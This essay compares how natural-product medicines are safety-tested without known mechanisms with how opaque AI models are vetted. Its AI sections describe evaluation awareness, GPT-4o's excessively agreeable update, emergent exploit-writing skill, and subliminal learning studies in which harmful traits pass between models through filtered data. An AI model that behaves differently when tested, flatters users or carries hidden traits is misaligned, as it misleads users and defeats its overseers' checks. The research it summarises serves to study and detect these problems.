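# What natural-product drug safety teaches about vetting opaque AI models

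## Medicines and AI models that work before anyone knows how

Drug companies and regulators judge a medicine's safety chiefly by giving it to cells, animals and people and recording what happens. They often do not know its mechanism of action, the chain of molecular events by which it produces its effect. This problem is oldest with natural products, which are chemicals made by living organisms or extracts containing many such chemicals. People took willow bark and opium for centuries before anyone could explain their effects chemically. Companies that build large AI models now have a similar problem, because they train a model first and test it afterwards to find out what it can do.

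Aspirin is the standard example of a medicine that worked before anyone knew how. Hippocrates knew in the fourth century BC that willow bark helped with inflammatory pain. Wood (2015), in *From plant extract to molecular panacea*, credits the first convincing demonstration that the bark lowers fever to Edward Stone, an English clergyman who wrote to the Royal Society about it in 1763. Stone had noticed that it tasted as bitter as Peruvian bark, the source of quinine and an established malaria remedy. He also believed that cures tend to grow near the causes of disease, and willows grow in wet ground. These were poor reasons to expect willow bark to work, but it did. He dried a pound of it beside a baker's oven for three months, tried a little of the powder on himself, took more when nothing bad happened, and gave it to about 50 people over five years. A few recovered only partly until he added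 some Peruvian bark, which Wood takes as a sign that they had malaria. Stone could see that his patients' fevers had fallen, but not what had caused the fevers or how the powder worked.

In 1897 chemists at the German company Bayer made a stable derivative of the active ingredient. Bayer's research director tested it in animals, and the company put it on sale in 1899 as Aspirin, according to the review *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*. People had been taking the drug for 72 years when John Vane's team at the Wellcome Foundation in England showed how it works in 1971. Aspirin blocks cyclooxygenases, enzymes that the body needs to make prostaglandins, signalling molecules involved in pain and inflammation. The discovery also explained the old complaint that aspirin can make the stomach bleed, since one form of the enzyme occurs in the stomach lining.

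Modafinil, a modern synthetic drug, shows the same delay. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998, and doctors prescribe it for excessive sleepiness in people with narcolepsy, sleep apnoea or shift work disorder. Its US label, Cephalon's *PROVIGIL (modafinil) tablets, for oral use, C-IV* (2022), still states that the mechanism "is unknown". In laboratory assays, modafinil blocks the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears the signalling chemical dopamine from the gaps between nerve cells, and the drug does not keep mice awake if they lack that transporter. These findings suggest that modafinil works through dopamine. But haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, cancels the wakefulness that amphetamine produces in rats and leaves modafinil's intact. Pharmacologists have no account that explains all these results.

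The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for discoveries whose answers come before their explanations. Like borrowing money, taking on this debt can be sensible. Few patients would turn down a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown, and Zittrain does not think they should. The problem arises in unfamiliar conditions, where it is hard to predict whether something will keep working without knowing why it worked before. Zittrain adds that the tests needed to rule out bad combinations multiply as the number of unexplained drugs grows, and that machine learning is creating the same debt in many fields at once. He proposes that society keep a record of where it relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers can study the dangerous gaps first and leave the trivial ones alone.

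### Why plants contain drugs at all

Plants cannot run from the animals that eat them and have no immune system like an animal's, so they defend themselves with chemicals. Wink (2015), in *Modes of Action of Herbal Medicines and Plant Secondary Metabolites*, puts the number of known secondary metabolites, compounds that plants make largely for defence and signalling, at more than 100,000. Natural selection favoured the ones that deterred plant-eating animals or held off microbes. "None of it evolved for us," the evolutionary biologist Noah Whiteman told Wilke (2024) in *A Conversation with Noah Whiteman*. The compounds affect people because many of them act on nerve receptors, ion channels and other proteins that plant-eating animals need to function, and humans share many of those proteins with insects.

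Selection of this kind makes a compound bioactive, but it does not make it safe for a species that played no part in that selection. The review *Preclinical Risk Assessment of Plant Lectins with Pharmacological Applications* points out that foxglove can poison anyone who eats it, and Wink lists digoxin, from a related foxglove, among the plant compounds that doctors use to treat heart failure. If anything, the defensive origin of these chemicals is a reason for suspicion, since a great many of them exist only because they hurt something.

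### From crude remedy to pure compound

To turn a remedy into a drug, chemists have to find out which of its many ingredients produces the effect. *Natural products in drug discovery* (Atanasov, Zotchev and colleagues, 2021) describes the classical procedure. Chemists use solvents to extract the chemicals from a plant or microbe, then test the crude extract for useful activity. If they find any, they split the extract into fractions, test each one, and split the active fraction again until they have a single pure compound. Because they choose what to keep by its effect, they can end up with a potent compound without knowing which protein it acts on. The paper describes finding that target as a separate, slow task.

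The German apothecary Friedrich Sertürner began working on opium in 1804, and his morphine was the first pure alkaloid (one of a large class of nitrogen-containing plant compounds) to be isolated, according to *Morphinan Alkaloids and Their Transformations*. Having a pure compound made morphine safer because doctors could measure the dose, but it didn't explain how the drug worked. Robert Robinson established morphine's structure in 1925, more than a century later, according to the history *The opioid receptor*. Researchers found the brain receptors it binds to only in the early 1970s, though doctors had known about morphine addiction since the nineteenth century, the *Review of Kyotorphin Research* notes.

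The cancer drug paclitaxel was found by brute-force search. Between 1960 and 1981, the US National Cancer Institute and the Department of Agriculture tested 115,000 extracts from more than 15,000 plants. Only paclitaxel had entered clinical trials when the programme closed, according to *Paclitaxel and Its Evolving Role in the Management of Ovarian Cancer*. A government botanist had sent in Pacific yew bark in 1962, and two contract chemists had identified the active ingredient by 1967. Researchers learned how the drug works well before it was approved. In 1979, they discovered that it acts on microtubules, the fibres a dividing cell uses to pull its chromosomes apart. *Historical Perspective and Current Trends in Anticancer Drug Development* explains that paclitaxel stabilises these fibres, so the cell gets stuck halfway through division and dies. The FDA approved the drug for ovarian cancer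 in 1992, according to *Sex Differences in Taxane Toxicities*.

The search for the malaria drug artemisinin started with old books. Liao (2009), in *Discovery of Artemisinin (Qinghaosu)*, describes how a Chinese group under the chemist Tu Youyou went through more than 2,000 herbal preparations in the late 1960s and the 1970s, picked out 640 recipes that might work against malaria, and tested over 380 extracts in infected rodents. An extract of sweet wormwood looked promising, but the group could not reproduce the result. Tu's group found a solution in a handbook from about 340 AD, whose author, Ge Hong, prepared the plant by wringing out its juice in cold water. According to *Natural Products That Changed Society*, the group switched to extraction at low temperature, could then reproduce the effect, and had crystals in 1972. Tradition was a better guide to preparing the plant than to what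 it treats. *Artemisinin Antimalarials* reports that the earliest known record of the plant is as a treatment for haemorrhoids, and that herbalists later used it for lice, boils and convulsions as well as fevers.

People can also be confident in a theory that turns out to be wrong. Atanasov and colleagues report that doctors first gave fumaric acid compounds to people with psoriasis because they believed the disease came from a metabolic deficiency that extra fumarate would correct. That belief was mistaken, but one of the compounds, dimethyl fumarate, does treat psoriasis, and in 2013 the FDA approved a version of it for multiple sclerosis.

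### The usual order of drug testing

A company that wants to sell a compound as a prescription medicine takes it through a standard sequence. Laboratory scientists first test it on isolated proteins and cells. They then dose animals to check for poisoning and choose a cautious starting dose for people. Human trials follow in three phases. In phase 1, a small group, usually of healthy volunteers, takes rising doses while doctors watch for side effects. In phase 2, doctors give the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients to get early evidence of whether it works and at what dose. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group, often thousands of patients. The regulator then reviews the evidence and approves or refuses the drug. Approval is followed by pharmacovigilance, the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines in use.

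Each stage can reveal things that the others miss, as modafinil's label shows. Monkeys trained to self-administer cocaine also self-administered modafinil, a warning about abuse that a trial of sleepy patients might never have produced. In clinical trials, 32 people took 1,000 to 1,600 milligrams a day, five to eight times the recommended dose, and none had a life-threatening reaction. After the drug went on the market, fatal overdoses were reported, some involving modafinil alone. Cephalon does not give the doses in those cases, so they do not contradict the trials. But 32 people is a small sample, and being under medical observation gave them some protection.

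### How an AI model gets its abilities

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations on numbers that stand for words. Other numbers, called parameters or weights, determine how the parts of the network connect, and a large model has billions or even trillions of them. Nobody knows how to choose good values in advance, so developers start with random ones, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, and give the model the simple task of predicting the next word in a piece of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times.

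A second round of training turns this text predictor into a usable assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview outlines a typical process. The company first trained the model on public internet text, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It then trained the model extensively to bring its behaviour into line with a written statement of values. During training, it saved snapshots, which are versions of the model with fixed weights.

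Developers can target particular skills by choosing what to train on, and they put a lot of effort into coding, but they do not write the skills in and have no list of what else the model will learn. A model can predict the next word of a French novel more easily if it has picked up French, and the next line of a program more easily if it can work out what the program does. Training tends to keep any adjustment that improves the predictions, whether or not anyone thought of it. Afterwards, developers can read every parameter and record the activity of every component while the model answers a question, but Quanta Magazine reports that they still cannot predict how it will respond to a new prompt. Such a model is opaque, meaning that its makers cannot fully explain its internal workings. The Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg likens the work to growing tomatoes, where the gardener waters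 and weeds but cannot say how the plant works.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows how large an unplanned ability can be. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the company's red team, the staff who probe its models for dangerous abilities. One test measured how often a model could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, which are working attacks. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits in the same test. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to find a way to take over a remote computer overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning. Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train the model to do this, and they call the skill "a downstream consequence of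 general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

Only Anthropic can vouch for that last claim, because outsiders have not seen the training data. Evidence for the ability itself also comes from outside the company. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and found a step up over earlier models, including in multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Epoch AI, a research group that gathered results from about fifteen security benchmarks, called the model a major advance in developing exploits, which is a separate skill from finding flaws. The ability was partly foreseeable even if unplanned, because a programmer who can repair a security flaw understands most of what is needed to exploit it. Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements made the model better at both. Anthropic had not aimed for this level of skill, but it already tested its models routinely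 for hacking ability and was watching for something like this. Testing showed how skilled the model was, and Anthropic then gave it only to selected partners.

### What the two cases have in common

Drugs and AI models are alike in one narrow respect, which is that people vet both mainly by observed effects. They test the product under a sample of conditions, record what it does, and infer what it will do in untested ones. The FDA did not deduce modafinil's safety from its structure, and Anthropic did not deduce Mythos Preview's conduct from its weights. Evaluators usually know something about mechanism too, as they did with paclitaxel. Anthropic also examined Mythos Preview using interpretability, the set of methods for finding out what happens inside a model when it produces an output.

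Plant evolution and next-word training are more loosely alike in that both produced effects nobody had asked for. This resemblance should not carry much weight, because developers do train their models for human users, while nothing adapted the yew for human use. What remains unknown also differs. Chemists know the complete atomic structure of modafinil but don't fully understand the body it enters, whereas with an AI model nobody understands the product itself.

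Three differences between drugs and AI models matter most for testing. A molecule is fixed, so a trial of modafinil from the 1990s still applies to a tablet sold today, while one snapshot of a model may behave differently from the next. Anthropic specifies that its published results describe the final snapshot unless it says otherwise. A molecule also does not react to being tested, whereas a model may detect that it is probably in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and Anthropic tries to measure it even when the model's answers give no sign of it. The third difference makes AI easier to test, because a developer can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for and replay any situation, while a doctor cannot copy a patient or give the same person a first dose twice. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview search the operating system OpenBSD about a thousand times, for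 less than $20,000 in total, and one of those runs found a 27-year-old flaw.

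## Establishing what the product contains and whether it stays the same

A safety result applies to later batches only if they contain what the tested sample contained. Natural-product chemists therefore start by identifying the species, what is in it and how much the next batch might differ. Errors at this stage can poison people, as they did in Belgium in the early 1990s when a slimming clinic unknowingly gave patients a kidney-damaging plant. AI developers have a similar problem, since the model behind a product name can change after testing.

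### From a plant to an active compound

A botanist identifies the plant and keeps a dried specimen, called a voucher, so that others can check the identification. This establishes the species, but not what a particular extract contains. *Multiparametric ECIS Profiling Complements Metabolic Endpoint Screening of Complex Plant Extracts* tested a seed extract on head and neck cancer cells. The study had a confirmed species and a voucher, but did not analyse the batch of extract it used. The only published analysis was of an extract made from the same seeds with a different solvent, and each solvent dissolves a different selection of a plant's chemicals.

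The next step after extraction is fractionation, the repeated splitting and testing that leads to a single active compound. A recent search for an antiviral shows how this works and why a purity figure can mislead. One commercial sample of isoquercitrin, a common plant compound, was about 90 per cent pure. It had saved every mouse in an experiment with lethal doses of Ebola, and it also blocked the COVID-19 virus in cell cultures. Isoquercitrin from another supplier, about 99 per cent pure, did not help infected hamsters. To find out why, Rebollar-Ramos, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel Residual Complexity Analysis Reveals Origin of Nanomolar Antiviral Bioactives of “Isoquercitrin”*, compared nine samples from seven suppliers. Only the 90 per cent sample worked, and a purer one from the same supplier did not. One of the inactive samples was labelled 99.6 per cent pure but was actually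 a close relative of isoquercitrin.

The team suspected an impurity, so they first removed the isoquercitrin from 3 grams of the sample with a method that separates compounds by how they divide between two liquids. They then tested every fraction for its ability to stop cells from fusing, which is a step in coronavirus infection. They tested each fraction in proportion to its share of the original sample, so that they would notice if any activity was lost. The isoquercitrin had no effect, and all the activity was in one small fraction. The team split that fraction again on a column, collected 100 tubes and tested them in pairs. They traced the activity to a family of previously unknown compounds, the dicitriosides, which made up less than 1 per cent of the molecules in the original sample.

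The two main dicitriosides stopped cell fusion at a twenty-fifth of the concentration that the original sample needed. A purity figure measures only amounts, so a trace impurity can account for the activity of a "pure" sample if it is potent enough. The potency and amount of these two compounds do not quite account for the full effect, so related compounds that the team did not isolate may have contributed. Mass spectrometry, the usual tool, did not clearly show the impurity. The team found it with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which detects hydrogen atoms in almost any organic molecule.

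Fractionation sometimes fails. It favours abundant compounds, according to *Cyclic Peptides as Modulators of Protein–Protein Interactions*, and activity can vanish when an ingredient breaks down, sticks to the column or works only with another.

Chemists also check for known compounds early on, so that they don't spend months purifying something they could have looked up. They call this dereplication. A mass spectrometer weighs the molecules in an extract and breaks them apart, and software compares the fragments with libraries of known compounds, as *Advances in Natural Product Extraction* explains. In antibiotic screening, researchers discard as many as half of all strains of actinomycetes, a group of bacteria that make many antibiotics, because they produce a known antibiotic, according to *False Novelty in Antibacterial Natural-Product Discovery*. *Bridging Discovery, Mechanism, and Application*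 describes one team that screened more than 40,000 fractions against disease-causing yeasts, found 450 active ones and ruled out familiar compounds before isolating anything. But a library search cannot recognise a compound that nobody has described, so it would not have identified the dicitriosides.

### Why one batch cannot stand for all

A botanical, meaning a product made from plants, fungi or algae, can contain hundreds of compounds, in amounts that depend on climate, growing conditions, harvest and processing. The Botanical Safety Consortium, which the FDA and two partner organisations launched in 2019 to find better toxicity tests for such products, regards this variability as a basic obstacle. Mitchell, Roe and colleagues (2025) write in the consortium's five-year review, *From Vision to Reality*, that it is difficult to treat one lot as representative.

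The consortium still tested only one lot of most botanicals. It bought 1 to 2 kilograms of each so that every laboratory could run its toxicity tests on the same material. This makes the laboratories' results comparable, but it cannot show how next year's harvest would behave. Mitchell and colleagues report that chemists screened three lots of green tea, picked one and identified major compounds that made up about 81 per cent of the extract's weight. The analysis was thorough by the standards of the field, but it left almost a fifth of the extract unaccounted for.

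Manufacturers cannot measure everything in every batch, so they usually measure a few marker compounds. *Therapeutic Applications of Natural Products in Biomedicine and Pharmacotherapy* gives the example of epigallocatechin gallate, the best-known compound in green tea. A marker shows whether a batch is roughly the right strength, but two batches with the same amount of it can differ in everything else. A chemical fingerprint is a better check. The chemist records the whole pattern of signals an extract gives on an instrument and compares it with that of a reference batch. The pattern still depends on the instrument, as the isoquercitrin sample showed.

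### Heparin in 2007 and 2008

Heparin is a blood thinner extracted from pig intestines. It consists of sugar chains of many lengths, so it has no single structure to check against. The US standard therefore relied on a test of its effect, which measured how well it prevented sheep plasma from clotting.

In November 2007 children on dialysis at a hospital in St Louis, Missouri, began to have sudden reactions such as facial swelling and low blood pressure. The hospital alerted health officials in early January. Investigators from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found similar cases elsewhere and traced them to heparin from Baxter, which began a recall on 17 January 2008. The CDC team counted 152 reactions in 113 patients in 13 states. Of the 54 reactions for which they knew the exact lot of heparin, 52 involved a contaminated lot.

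In March, the FDA and university laboratories identified the contaminant as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, using NMR and capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules by how fast they move in an electric field. Ordinary chondroitin sulfate is a cheap joint supplement made from animal cartilage. Someone had added sulfate groups to it, which made it resemble heparin. This form does not occur naturally in pig intestines, so careless processing could not explain it. The FDA suspected that someone in the Chinese supply chain had added it to save money, but nobody has established who. The agency received reports of 81 deaths with symptoms of this kind but could not say how many the contaminant had caused.

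The adulterated heparin passed the plasma test because the test measured only clotting, which the contaminant also slows, though less strongly than heparin does. The contaminant also triggers the release of bradykinin, a molecule that widens blood vessels, which explains the falls in blood pressure. In March 2008 the FDA published the NMR and electrophoresis methods for manufacturers to use, and the body that sets US drug standards made both compulsory that June. In 2009 the standards body also replaced the sheep plasma test with one that measures heparin's action on particular clotting enzymes.

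### L-tryptophan in 1989

The tryptophan disaster involved no fraud. L-tryptophan is an amino acid in ordinary food, and in the 1980s many Americans took it as a supplement for sleep or low mood. By the early 1980s manufacturers had switched from chemical synthesis to bacterial fermentation because it gave much higher yields, according to *L-Tryptophan*. In October 1989 doctors in New Mexico noticed severe muscle pain and very high counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, in patients who had all taken tryptophan. The illness, eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome, affected more than 1,500 people in the United States and killed over 30.

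Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) recount in *Simultaneous determination of l-tryptophan impurities in meat products* that people first blamed the outbreak on tryptophan itself. Suspicion then moved to the Japanese manufacturer Showa Denko. In a 1990 case-control study, the epidemiologist Edward Belongia and colleagues found that 29 of 30 patients had taken that company's tryptophan, compared with 21 of 35 users who stayed well. Chemists found more than 60 impurities in the company's product, and Lee and colleagues list six that later work linked to the outbreak. The product was over 99 per cent pure, so an ordinary purity limit would not have stopped it.

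Showa Denko made two changes around the start of 1989, and the dispute is over their role in causing this. The company brought in a new, genetically engineered strain of bacterium, and in some batches it cut the amount of powdered carbon used to filter out impurities. Critics of genetic engineering blamed the strain, while its defenders blamed the reduced carbon. Belongia's team found that the lots patients had taken were more likely to have been made with both the new strain and less carbon. But the company had often made the two changes in the same batches, and the sample was too small to separate their effects. Researchers later found cases from before the new strain came into use, so the strain cannot be the whole explanation. The changes may also have worked together, with the bacteria making more of an impurity and the reduced carbon removing less of it.

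*Detection of impurities in dietary supplements containing l-tryptophan* describes a check of nine current brands for these impurities, prompted by the outbreak. Showa Denko presumably considered its changes ordinary factory improvements, and its tryptophan did not need new approval because it was a supplement ingredient. But a company selling a prescription drug in the United States must get the FDA's approval before it distributes batches made with a major manufacturing change.

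### What counts as the same AI model

The name of an AI model usually refers to a whole service. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list its parts: the weights, a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), and possibly tools such as web search, filters that block misuse, and settings that control how the model picks its words. The company can change any of these without changing the name.

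Testers also use different versions for different purposes. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview partly in a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which is useful for measuring dangerous skills because refusals would otherwise hide them. Results from that version are little help in estimating how often the released model refuses. Results from the released version do not cover its use by a customer who gives it different instructions and connects it to a payment system. Staff may also use a model before its final tests are done. Anthropic gave its employees an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review, and published results for the final snapshot six weeks later.

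Updates can also reach the public without notice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users noticed that the model had become excessively agreeable. OpenAI said the training had given too much weight to users' immediate approval, and it withdrew the update within four days. The model's name had stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it the week before could not tell whether their results still held.

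A dated snapshot is supposed to prevent this, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that it does. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months and recorded the code that OpenAI returned to identify its server configuration. Four of the six names were dated snapshots, and each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. A new code may mean only a different machine or software version, so the variety of codes does not show that the models behaved differently.

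In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured behaviour directly by asking four models how much to invest in a start-up and varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, only a GPT-4.1 snapshot from April 2025 was still available under its old identifier. Facchini gave it identical prompts, with 5,400 calls each time, and found a different overall pattern of bias (p = 0.005). For example, the advantage for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. No single change survived the strictest statistical correction, so the evidence supports a general shift but not any particular change. A repeat five weeks later detected no further change, which makes random variation a less likely explanation. Facchini cannot tell whether OpenAI changed how it ran the model or replaced the model itself.

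Outsiders can detect some changes to a model with methods similar to chemical fingerprinting. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal a change as small as a single step of further training. Many services do not disclose these probabilities, but anyone can collect a cruder signal, such as one-word answers to questions like "Name a color". *Forty Questions* (2026) reports that researchers could use forty such answers to pick out the right model from 94 candidates 92.5 per cent of the time. These checks can show that a model has changed, but not whether the change matters for safety.

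When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, its policy was to update its published risk analysis for any model that was "significantly more capable" than those it had already covered. This is a reasonable trigger for retesting dangerous skills, but it would miss a change like GPT-4o's, which affected the model's manner and not its abilities. Facchini argues that changes to the model, rather than a fixed schedule, should trigger new audits, and that every response should state which version produced it. Full retesting after every server change would be impractical, but a company could run a short set of behavioural tests after any change to the weights, system prompt, tools or filters, and repeat the full set if the results change. The company would have to announce such changes. Facchini reviewed providers' documents and found notice periods ranging from none to six months.

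### Traits that pass between models in unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the "student", on text from another, the "teacher", to make a smaller and cheaper model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits even when the text is unrelated to those traits.

Researchers told a "teacher" model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction had no such effect. The researchers got a more worrying result with a teacher they had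 trained to write insecure code. That training had made it give harmful answers on other subjects too. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output, but a student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of ordinary questions, compared with under 1 per cent for control students.

The trait mostly failed to pass between models that started from different weights. Cloud's team proved, for a simplified case, that a small training step on a teacher's output cannot move a student away from the teacher if both began with the same weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more concrete explanation. The owl instruction pushes the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student with the same internal layout can best imitate those numbers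 by learning the same push, which also affects what it writes about animals.

Later experiments have given conflicting results on how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they trained a small add-on to the student, a common shortcut known as LoRA, but not when they adjusted all the weights. The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers under the prompt it had trained with and in 13 per cent without it, against a baseline of 9 per cent. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) transmitted a trait by adjusting all the weights of a small model, so LoRA cannot be essential. They also transmitted traits between different models, though much less reliably. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model,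 97 per cent of students showed the trait more strongly than any control did, compared with 14 per cent between the Pythia and OLMo families.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested something closer to a real safety problem than owls and wolves. They trained one copy of a model to accept risks to people in pursuit of a business goal and another copy to avoid them. Both teachers then answered the same science questions. The researchers kept only the correct answers, trained students with different base models on them, and gave the students business dilemmas. One student avoided harm 59 per cent of the time after learning from the cautious teacher, and 31 per cent after learning from the other. Yet two standard tests of whether models refuse harmful requests showed no consistent difference between the two groups of students. A second pair of teachers had a weaker effect, and one of their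 students showed hardly any.

Much as in the heparin case, the material passes the usual checks and still carries something harmful. The effect also depends on something like a dose. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the measured strength of a hidden trait rose from 2.0 to 8.5 as the training set grew from 10,000 to 60,000 examples. A small part of the material can carry much of the effect. When Tang and Yen had the students ignore the roughly 2 per cent of word positions where the two teachers would have chosen differently, the gap in harm avoidance narrowed from 28 percentage points to 20 in one kind of student and from 23 to 10 in another.

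The comparison fails for removing the problem. Oversulfated chondroitin sulfate is a separate substance, so a chemist can isolate it and make heparin without it. A hidden trait is a statistical pattern spread across text that is otherwise fine. Tang and Yen had other models rewrite the teachers' answers, and the difference between the students persisted. The effect also depends on the model being trained, since the same numbers can change one model and not another. Recording which model wrote each piece of training data, and testing that model, is probably more useful to developers than inspecting the data.

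A model can also pass a hidden trait to models trained on its output, whereas a contaminant does not reproduce. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built chains in which each model trained only on numbers generated by the one before. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6 per cent of its answers about animals and the tenth in 21.1 per cent, while the original model never did in 300 attempts. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because the researchers chose two of the three starting teachers for producing plenty of usable numbers. When they removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of the models' internal activity still showed the trait.

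## Screening compounds for off-target effects

Once chemists know what a product contains, pharmacologists can test which of the body's proteins it acts on. The protein a drug is meant to act on is its target, and any other protein it acts on is an off-target. *The Missing Enzymes* (Maciag and Karamyan, 2025) cites estimates that an average small-molecule drug interacts with about 6 to 12 proteins. To catch dangerous interactions early, companies run a compound through a safety panel, a fixed set of laboratory tests against targets already linked to harm in people. Recently marketed drugs have far fewer off-target interactions than those approved over a decade ago, so the screening probably helps. But a panel can only detect interactions with the targets it includes. Two drugs derived from a fungus damaged patients' hearts by acting on a target that was missing from the panel.

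### How a safety panel works

A company first chooses its target proteins, looking for good evidence that they cause side effects, especially in the heart, lungs and brain. It also includes close relatives of the intended target, since a compound that binds to one often binds to the others. It then considers cost and whether a reliable test exists. *Safetyome and specialized panels for over 3,000 phenotypes* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual panel size at about 70 to 200 targets.

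A laboratory then tests the compound against every target at a single concentration. *Are Non-animal Systemic Safety Assessments Protective?* gives 10 micromolar as the standard default, which is about 4 milligrams per litre for a drug molecule of ordinary size. In a binding test, the laboratory mixes the protein with a labelled molecule known to bind it, adds the compound, and measures how much of that molecule the compound displaces. For an enzyme, it measures how much the compound slows the reaction. A change of more than 50 per cent counts as a hit.

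Measuring a compound's effect at a single concentration gives a rough idea of its potency. Pharmacologists describe potency by the IC50, the concentration that produces half the maximum inhibition. In the simplest case, the effect at a concentration C, as a fraction of the maximum, is C / (C + IC50). At a screening concentration of 10 micromolar, a compound with an IC50 of 10 micromolar gives 50 per cent inhibition. An IC50 of 1 micromolar gives 91 per cent, as *ADME studies and preliminary safety pharmacology of LDT5* points out, and an IC50 of 100 micromolar gives only 9 per cent. A 50 per cent cut-off therefore roughly separates compounds with an IC50 below 10 micromolar from weaker ones. Most results between 25 and 50 per cent need repeating because they vary more from one experiment to the next, according to *Mutacin 1140 Lantibiotic Variants Are Efficacious Against Clostridium difficile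 Infection*, which put variants of a bacterial antibiotic through a panel.

The laboratory then tests each hit at a range of concentrations to measure its IC50 properly. *Structure-based discovery of highly bioavailable, covalent, broad-spectrum coronavirus MPro inhibitors* used five concentrations. A binding test may not show whether a compound switches the protein on or blocks it, so pharmacologists sometimes need a further test in living cells.

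Finally, they compare the result with the amount of drug in patients. The safety margin is the concentration at which an unwanted effect begins, usually taken as the concentration that produces half the maximum effect, divided by the free concentration in patients' blood. Suppose a compound has an unwanted effect at 3 micromolar, and patients on the highest dose have 1 micromolar in their blood, nine-tenths of it bound to proteins. Only the remaining 0.1 micromolar is free to act on anything else, so the margin is 3 / 0.1 = 30. Someone who forgot about protein binding would calculate a margin of 3 and might drop a good drug.

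Most hits have wide margins. *A preclinical secondary pharmacology resource illuminates target-adverse drug reaction associations* reports 6,783 margins, based on blood levels for 937 drugs. The median was 2.4 at the drug's intended target, 80 at off-targets already in the literature and 353 at previously unpublished off-targets. Many of these off-target effects would never appear at normal doses. But most of the drugs had reached the market, so new compounds may well have narrower margins.

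A margin is also reliable only to the extent that the level in blood is a guide to the level in the heart or brain, and that the compound itself does the harm rather than something the body turns it into. The standard concentration of 10 micromolar can also be too low. *Are Non-animal Systemic Safety Assessments Protective?* describes repeating the screen at 100 micromolar for six chemicals that damaged cells only above that level, including caffeine and the epilepsy drug valproic acid. Patients on valproic acid can have several times 10 micromolar of it free in their blood, so the usual screen would test a lower concentration than they are exposed to.

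### The 44-target panel and the compulsory heart test

Neither the FDA nor its European counterpart specifies a general panel, so companies worked one out themselves. In 2012 scientists from AstraZeneca, GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis and Pfizer proposed a list of 44 targets:

| Type of target | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane receptors | 24 | Pass signals from hormones and other messengers into the cell |
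| Ion channels | 8 | Let charged atoms through the cell membrane |
| Enzymes | 6 | Speed up chemical reactions |
| Transporters | 3 | Clear chemical messengers from the gaps between nerve cells |
| Nuclear receptors | 2 | Respond to hormones and control genes |
| Kinase | 1 | Changes other proteins by attaching phosphate |

Some of these have already come up as the targets of useful drugs, including the receptor that morphine acts on, the dopamine transporter that modafinil blocks, and both forms of the enzyme that aspirin blocks. The list understandably emphasizes membrane receptors. *Decoding GPCR signaling in living cells to advance early therapeutic discovery* (Palladino, Patarra and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 35 per cent of marketed drugs work through the large family to which these receptors belong, and that acting on the wrong member can cause side effects.

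The testing company Eurofins sells the same 44 tests as a package. *In Vitro Characterization of a Biaryl Amide Anti-virulence Compound* reports that an experimental treatment for yeast infections reached 50 per cent in only 2 of the 44 tests. That is a hit rate under 5 per cent, which by convention makes the compound "selective".

Of the 44 targets, only hERG, a potassium channel in heart muscle cells, is compulsory for every new drug. After each beat, potassium flows out through the channel and helps reset the cell's voltage for the next one. A drug that blocks hERG delays this reset, which lengthens the QT interval on an electrocardiogram and can trigger torsade de pointes, a fast, disordered rhythm that can kill. Around 2000, companies withdrew several popular drugs, including the hay fever drug terfenadine and the heartburn drug cisapride, after patients died this way. The international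 guideline S7B, adopted in 2005, made testing for the effect a standard requirement.

Regulators had unusually good reasons to single out hERG. The arrhythmia is too rare for an ordinary clinical trial to catch, and few people would accept a risk of sudden death to treat hay fever. Molecules with very different structures block the channel, so chemists can't rule out the problem by looking at a formula. Regulators also had evidence about what margin is enough. In 2003 William Redfern and colleagues compared data on 100 drugs and provisionally suggested a margin of 30, the same figure as in the example above.

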